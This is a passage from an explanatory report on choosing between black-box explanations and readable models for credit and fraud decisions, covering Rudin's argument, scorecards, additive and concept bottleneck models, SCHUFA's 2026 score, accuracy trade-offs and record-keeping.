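Team A is doing useful work, while team B does no better than if it overturned decisions at random. A company that monitored only the override rate would think the two teams were equally good. It should report both kinds of override and, where it can, their financial cost.

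Time per case also has to be interpreted alongside the other figures. Taking ten seconds longer may be worthwhile if the team catches 15 more errors in every 100, but not if it catches no more than before. Confidence is most informative for the errors that reviewers missed. If reviewers felt sure of their decisions on 20% of missed errors without an explanation and 35% with one, the explanation has made mistakes harder to notice, because reviewers are less likely to ask a colleague about a case they feel sure of.

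If the genuine explanation does no better than the placebo, the company should take it off the reviewer's first screen and try something else, such as showing the missing payment history. The company may still owe the customer an explanation.

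## Choosing between explaining a model and using one that can be read

If explanations don't help reviewers catch a model's mistakes, a company can replace the model with a readable one instead of changing the explanations. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) argues that companies should do this whenever a decision can seriously harm someone and a readable model performs as well.

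### Rudin's argument

Rudin thinks a readable model usually performs as well as an unreadable one when the data consist of meaningful, named features. In a project to predict failures in New York City's electricity grid, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1%. Being able to read the results helped the team find errors in the data, and fixing those errors improved the predictions significantly. COMPAS, a commercial score for the risk of reoffending, uses more than 130 factors, yet a list of three rules about age, sex and past offences had similar error rates on data from one Florida county.

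Rudin also argues that an explanation of a black box must sometimes be wrong, because if it always matched the model, the company could use the explanation instead of the model. An explanation that matches the model 90% of the time is wrong the other 10%, and the reader doesn't know when. This is a good objection to explanations that approximate a complicated model with a simple one. It doesn't apply to a counterfactual found by rerunning the model, because that uses the model's real outputs. Rudin objects to counterfactuals for a different reason, which is that they don't help a reviewer combine the score with a fact the model never had.

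Long inputs are also more likely to contain mistakes. If clerks mistype 1% of entries, about 73% of forms with 130 entries contain at least one error.

Rudin suggests a rule against using a black box where an equally accurate readable model exists. A weaker proposal would only require companies to report how accurate the readable alternatives are, but they would still have to build a readable model to do so.

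### Replies to Rudin

In *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, Selbæk and Hammer (2026) tested how much of what a model has learned is conveyed by an explanation. They turned Shapley values into one curve per feature, added up the curves and used the total to make predictions. The AUROC figures below are averages over real datasets. The figures for the black boxes and their explanations are also averaged over four types of model.

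| Predictor | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Black-box models | 0.917 |
| Additive model fitted to the data | 0.900 |
| Predictor rebuilt from Shapley values | 0.895 |
| Linear model | 0.883 |

Selbæk and Hammer lean toward keeping the black box, since it is the most accurate and its explanations convey nearly as much as the additive model does. But the figures support Rudin at least as well. They say the black box's remaining advantage comes from interactions between features, which the added-up curves can't convey, so the explanation leaves out the part that justified using the black box. They also accept that the debate depends on matters their measure doesn't cover, such as whether people can contest a decision.

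*Explainability Is in the Mind of the Beholder* (2021) gives another reply, a practical one: readable models take work specific to each field, and nobody can retrofit one to a system already in use. A bank that buys its fraud score from a payment network may be unable to choose the model.

Models designed to be readable can also be hard to understand. *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (2025) cites a study of public-policy decisions in which these models were not inherently easier to explain than black boxes. A company should give its reviewers the same seeded-error test with either kind of model.

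Rudin's case for interpretable models is weakest when the data is raw payment histories. A list of 500 transactions has no feature such as "income has become less regular" until someone thinks of it and writes code to calculate it.

### Scorecards and additive models

A *scorecard* gives points for each fact about an applicant and adds them up. Lenders usually sort each variable into ranges first. Kanziga, Gaba and Kanamugire (2026), in *Interpretable hybrid credit scoring for thin-file and underbanked populations*, describe the standard way to give each range a number, called its weight of evidence:

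weight of evidence = ln(share of good payers in the range / share of defaulters in the range)

If 20% of good payers and 10% of defaulters have held an account for over ten years, that range is given a value of ln(20/10), or about 0.69. Logistic regression is then used to set the weight of each variable. Rudin says that rounding the results to whole points afterwards tends to reduce accuracy, and prefers algorithms that search directly for the best whole-number points.

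An *additive model* replaces the points with curves, and can include a few pairs of features:

log-odds = b + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fⱼₖ(xⱼ, xₖ)

An *explainable boosting machine* learns these curves from many small decision trees, each limited to one feature or one chosen pair of features. Anyone can plot the curves and look up what a given value contributes.

The payment model from the first section turns out to be an additive model in disguise. Substituting its two formulas into the decision head gives

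log-odds = −3 + a + d + 2ad

In this model, which needs no embedding, the combination of amount and device now has its own term, 2ad. The bank can report that term as a separate reason, so it doesn't need a rule for dividing the term between amount and device.

In *BAM*, Koike (2026) finds that the surfaces explainable boosting machines learn for pairs of features are so jagged that practitioners can't check them against what they know. Koike's alternative forces every surface into a simple hump. On six datasets, it was about as accurate as additive models that leave out feature pairs and nearly as accurate as those that include them.

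Neither method makes an embedding readable, since a clear curve for coordinate 112 is no help if nobody knows what the coordinate means.

### SCHUFA's published score

On 17 March 2026, SCHUFA replaced its credit score with a scorecard that consumers can recalculate themselves. In *The 2026 SCHUFA score reforms and implications for financial services firms*, Huertas reports that the old score used about 250 data attributes and the new one uses twelve criteria. Huertas considers the change effectively unavoidable after the CJEU's rulings. SCHUFA says the new score runs from 100 to 999 points and that consumers and companies now see the same score.

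The points for past payment problems are public. SCHUFA awards 264 points to someone with none, 100 to someone who has just settled one, 135 a year after settlement and 152 from two years after. It gives no score while a debt remains open. A person who has just settled a debt can therefore work out, without any attribution method, that the payment problem lowered their score by 164 points.

SCHUFA reports that 83% of people stayed in the same score class, 9% moved up and 8% moved down. It also says the new score predicts well and that tests by SCHUFA's customers confirmed this, but Huertas gives no accuracy figures, so outsiders can't calculate how much accuracy SCHUFA gave up by simplifying the score.

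*Der neue SCHUFA-Score* (2026), a report by the German federation of consumer organisations (vzbv), describes complaints from people who still couldn't find out why their score had fallen. One had more than €300,000 available, no debts and a score of 695. The federation selected striking cases from its advice centres, so they don't show how common the problem is.

Many of the complaints are about whether the criteria are fair. People asked why moving house or switching to a cheaper provider should count against them. A 22-year-old objected to losing points for a short history, although, according to Biallo (2026), SCHUFA says age is not a criterion. Publishing the points lets people raise these objections, which nobody could do with coordinate 112, but it doesn't resolve them.

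### Concept bottleneck models

A *concept bottleneck model* predicts a set of named properties, called concepts, from raw data such as images, letters or payment histories, then computes the decision from those concepts alone. A lender might choose "irregular income", "recent cash advances" and "rent paid on time" as concepts, and would need people to label examples of each. A reviewer who sees that the model is wrong about the income can correct that concept and recalculate the decision.

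Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, explain the main ways to train one. The lender can train the two parts separately, so that the second learns only from the true labels. Or it can train them together, minimising

λ × (error on the concepts) + (error on the decision)

With a small λ, training mostly optimizes for correct decisions. The model can then encode other information in the concept values, which is called *leakage*.

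If any value above 0.5 counts as "irregular income", the model could give 0.6 to people with irregular incomes who live in postcodes with few defaults, and 0.9 to those in postcodes with many. The reviewer would see the correct label, "irregular income: yes", in both cases, but the postcode would still affect the decision.

Parisini and colleagues produced this effect in a small experiment. The model had to learn two yes-or-no concepts and answer yes if either was true. When λ was 0.01, the model's value for the first concept also strongly predicted the second concept and the final answer.

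Leakage is easy to miss because it doesn't make the model less accurate. To look for it, an auditor can predict the outcome once from the true concept labels and once from the model's concept values. If the model's values predict better, they carry information beyond the concepts they are named for. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) applied two leakage measures to four designs, and one design scored almost zero on both because it bypassed its concepts and predicted the answer from the image. The auditor should therefore also change a concept and check that the decision changes.

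Rounding each concept to 0 or 1 and training the parts separately prevents leakage, but the model can then use only the listed concepts. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that concept lists are nearly always incomplete in practice, so some leakage is often necessary for good accuracy. It proposes training the model to decide well even after someone has corrected all its concepts.

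That is a reasonable position for identifying birds from photographs, a common test for these models. It is much riskier for credit, where the unnamed information could stand in for religion or ethnicity, and the refusal letter would list only the named concepts. Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that such shortcuts are a legitimate concern but doesn't try to address them. A lender should prefer the strict version and add concepts until the accuracy is acceptable.

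### What readability costs

Published comparisons differ widely on how much accuracy is lost by using a readable model. *Algorithmic Fairness as a Risk-Management Problem in Banking and Insurance* (Alcarva, 2026) used 20,000 applications to a digital lender in southern Europe. Logistic regression had an AUROC of 0.734 and a neural network 0.792, a large difference for credit scoring.

The network also treated groups less equally. The disparate-impact ratio, which divides a disadvantaged group's rate of favourable decisions by everyone else's, was 0.67 for logistic regression and 0.58 for the network, although neither model used sensitive attributes. Training the model to hide group membership raised the ratio to 0.84, with an AUROC of 0.765. A low ratio calls for an investigation, but the French supervisor ACPR (2026) stresses that a disparity is not necessarily discrimination.

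The gap of 0.058 probably overstates how much performance is lost by using a readable model, because logistic regression is one of the simplest. In Selbæk and Hammer's data, an additive model scored halfway between the linear model and the black boxes. A fair test would use an additive model with pairwise interactions and give engineers time to improve its features.

The closest comparison of models with and without embeddings comes from Nubank. *Your Spending Needs Attention* (Braithwaite, Cavalcanti and colleagues, 2025) combined an embedding of each customer's transactions with ordinary named features to predict default. Without new sources of data, AUROC rose by 1.25% relative to a baseline of boosted trees, which would take a baseline of 0.80 to 0.81. Nubank considered this gain worth deploying to every customer in one market, and at that scale it may well be. But boosted trees aren't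 readable either, so the result shows the value of adding embeddings, not the full loss of accuracy from using a scorecard.

Named features can capture much of the useful information in a transaction history. *AI-BAAM* (2025), a study of small businesses in Malaysia, used features from bank statements in a logistic regression. A measure of the distance between the scores of good and bad accounts was 24 with application data alone, 74 with bank statements alone and 97 with both. International Banker's *To Improve Financial Inclusion, AI-Powered Credit Models Must Be Transparent and Contestable* (2026) suggests features that would suit a scorecard, such as how much income fluctuates, how often the account is overdrawn and how much money is left each month after essentials.

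### Measuring the price on your own data

A lender should train every candidate model on the same earlier period, test them all on the same later one, and compare them at the approval rate it uses. A difference in AUROC is a poor guide to how much more money one model would make than another.

Suppose the lender has 10,000 past borrowers with known outcomes, and each model picks the 7,000 it considers safest. The scorecard's choices include 420 defaulters and the embedding model's include 385, a difference of 35. Most people are on both lists, so the uncertainty comes from the defaulters on only one. If 90 are only on the scorecard's list and 55 only on the other, the 95% interval is roughly

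35 ± 1.96 × √(90 + 55) = 35 ± 24

At £3,000 per default, the embedding model would save between £33,000 and £177,000. The lender can weigh this saving against the extra cost of validating the model, storing its records and answering complaints about it. It should also compare approval rates between groups, as Alcarva did.

The test leaves out everyone the lender refused, because nobody knows whether they would have repaid. A model that is better at finding good borrowers among them does not score higher for it.

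### Mixed designs

A company can, for example, use an embedding to order its review queue and leave each decision to a scorecard or a person. No one is then refused because of the embedding, though some people wait longer. But if staff only reach the first 200 cases, the order determines who gets reviewed at all, so the company has to test and explain the ordering like any other decision.

A lender can also use the embedding to find ideas for its scorecard. Engineers look at cases where the embedding model is right and the scorecard is wrong, and search for a pattern they can name, such as four cash advances in a week. They calculate it directly from the records, add it to the scorecard and measure how much of the accuracy gap between the two models it closes. The live system then doesn't need the embedding. This takes skilled staff and may not close the whole gap, but it is the best first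 step for a lender whose embedding model clearly outperforms its scorecard.

Kanziga and colleagues keep both models in use. Boosted trees learn to predict the scorecard's errors, and the system adds a weighted correction to the scorecard's probability. For each person, it also reports the readable share:

readable share = scorecard probability / (scorecard probability + size of correction)

On a Taiwanese dataset of credit defaults, the combination had an AUROC of 0.776, which was 0.057 above logistic regression and level with boosted trees. On survey data from four East African countries, used to predict who had a bank account, the gain over logistic regression was only 0.015.

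In the East African data, rural people and people with less education were more likely to get less readable decisions. The proportion of people for whom the correction dominated (a readable share below 0.7) was 18 percentage points higher in rural than in urban areas, and 32 points higher among people with at most primary education than among those with more. Gender made almost no difference.

Part of that gap may come from the formula. A correction of 0.05 leaves a readable share of 92% when the scorecard's probability is 0.60, but only 50% when the probability is 0.05. Groups with fewer bank accounts tend to get low probabilities, and so low readable shares, even when the correction is no larger. Kanziga and colleagues acknowledge that the measure favours high probabilities and suggest log-odds as an alternative. A lender that copies the design should switch to log-odds before drawing conclusions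 about fairness.

### Records for reconstructing a decision

Anyone with the facts and the table of points can reconstruct a scorecard decision. Reconstructing a decision based on an embedding takes more information, which the company has to save when it makes the decision.

| Record | Why a later reviewer needs it |
|---|---|
| Snapshot of the inputs, including the payment history and calculated averages | Balances, averages and corrected entries change |
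| Versions of the encoder, any adapter, the decision head and the rules | A different version may give a different score |
| The vector | It shows whether a rerun of the encoder gives the same result |
| Score, threshold and action taken | The company may have moved the threshold since |
| Reference cases and attribution settings | Another reference can change the main reason |
| Retrieved neighbours, with their similarities and their labels on that day | New cases enter the search index, and investigators revise old labels |
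| What the reviewer saw and decided | It shows whether a person had enough information to disagree |

The company needs to keep the inputs as well as the vector, because without them nobody can check a fact or find out how a different fact would have affected the decision. It also needs working copies of the old models for as long as people can challenge the decisions. It can test its records by rerunning a random sample of past decisions each month and investigating any score that doesn't match the original. Stored vectors need the same protection as the personal data behind them.

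Even when a score is readable, lenders need to record its version. SCHUFA's old and new scores will both remain available until the end of 2028, and an old score of 98.5% doesn't convert to 985 points on the new scale. A lender that records only "SCHUFA score", without the version, won't be able to explain its refusals.

### When the encoder changes

Suppose engineers retrain the encoder in the payment example, and the new version rotates every vector by 45 degrees. If they forget to retrain the decision head, the fraud probability for the large payment on a known device rises from 0.27 to 0.78. This exceeds the review threshold of 0.5, although the payment has not changed.

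Retraining the head corrects this error, but the old threshold may still be wrong. A threshold of 0.9 that used to stop 0.5% of payments might now stop 0.3% or 1%. Similarity thresholds are at least as fragile, since a cosine that indicates a close match with one encoder can mean very little with another.

Changing the encoder also invalidates explanations based on probes, erasure directions and sparse-autoencoder features, because these describe positions in the old embedding space. Reason codes refer to named inputs, so their wording still applies, but the new model may weight those inputs differently. The company therefore has to recompute every stored embedding, reset its thresholds on recent cases and repeat its tests of the explanations. Comparing a new vector with an old one gives a meaningless number, and the software may not raise an error.

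### Which model to use

The table below is a judgment, not a legal test. A gain is *clear* if the low end of its interval exceeds the extra cost of using the embedding model. Stakes include the harm to people a weaker model fails to protect, such as a customer who loses their savings to a fraudster.

| Stakes | Easy to reverse? | Accuracy gain from embeddings | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| High, such as a loan or a job | No | Small or uncertain | Scorecard or additive model |
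| High | No | Clear | Look for named features that close the gap. If one remains, let the embedding order the queue, and have a person with the full record decide |
| High, such as a frozen account | Yes, within hours | Clear | The embedding model may act provisionally, with prompt human review and a tested explanation |
| High | Yes, within hours | Small or uncertain | Scorecard or additive model, with a quick appeal |
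| Low, such as one declined payment | Yes | Clear | The embedding model may decide, with regular checks on a random sample |
| Low | Either | Small or uncertain | The readable model, which is cheaper to maintain |
| Low | No | Clear | The embedding model may propose, and a person confirms |
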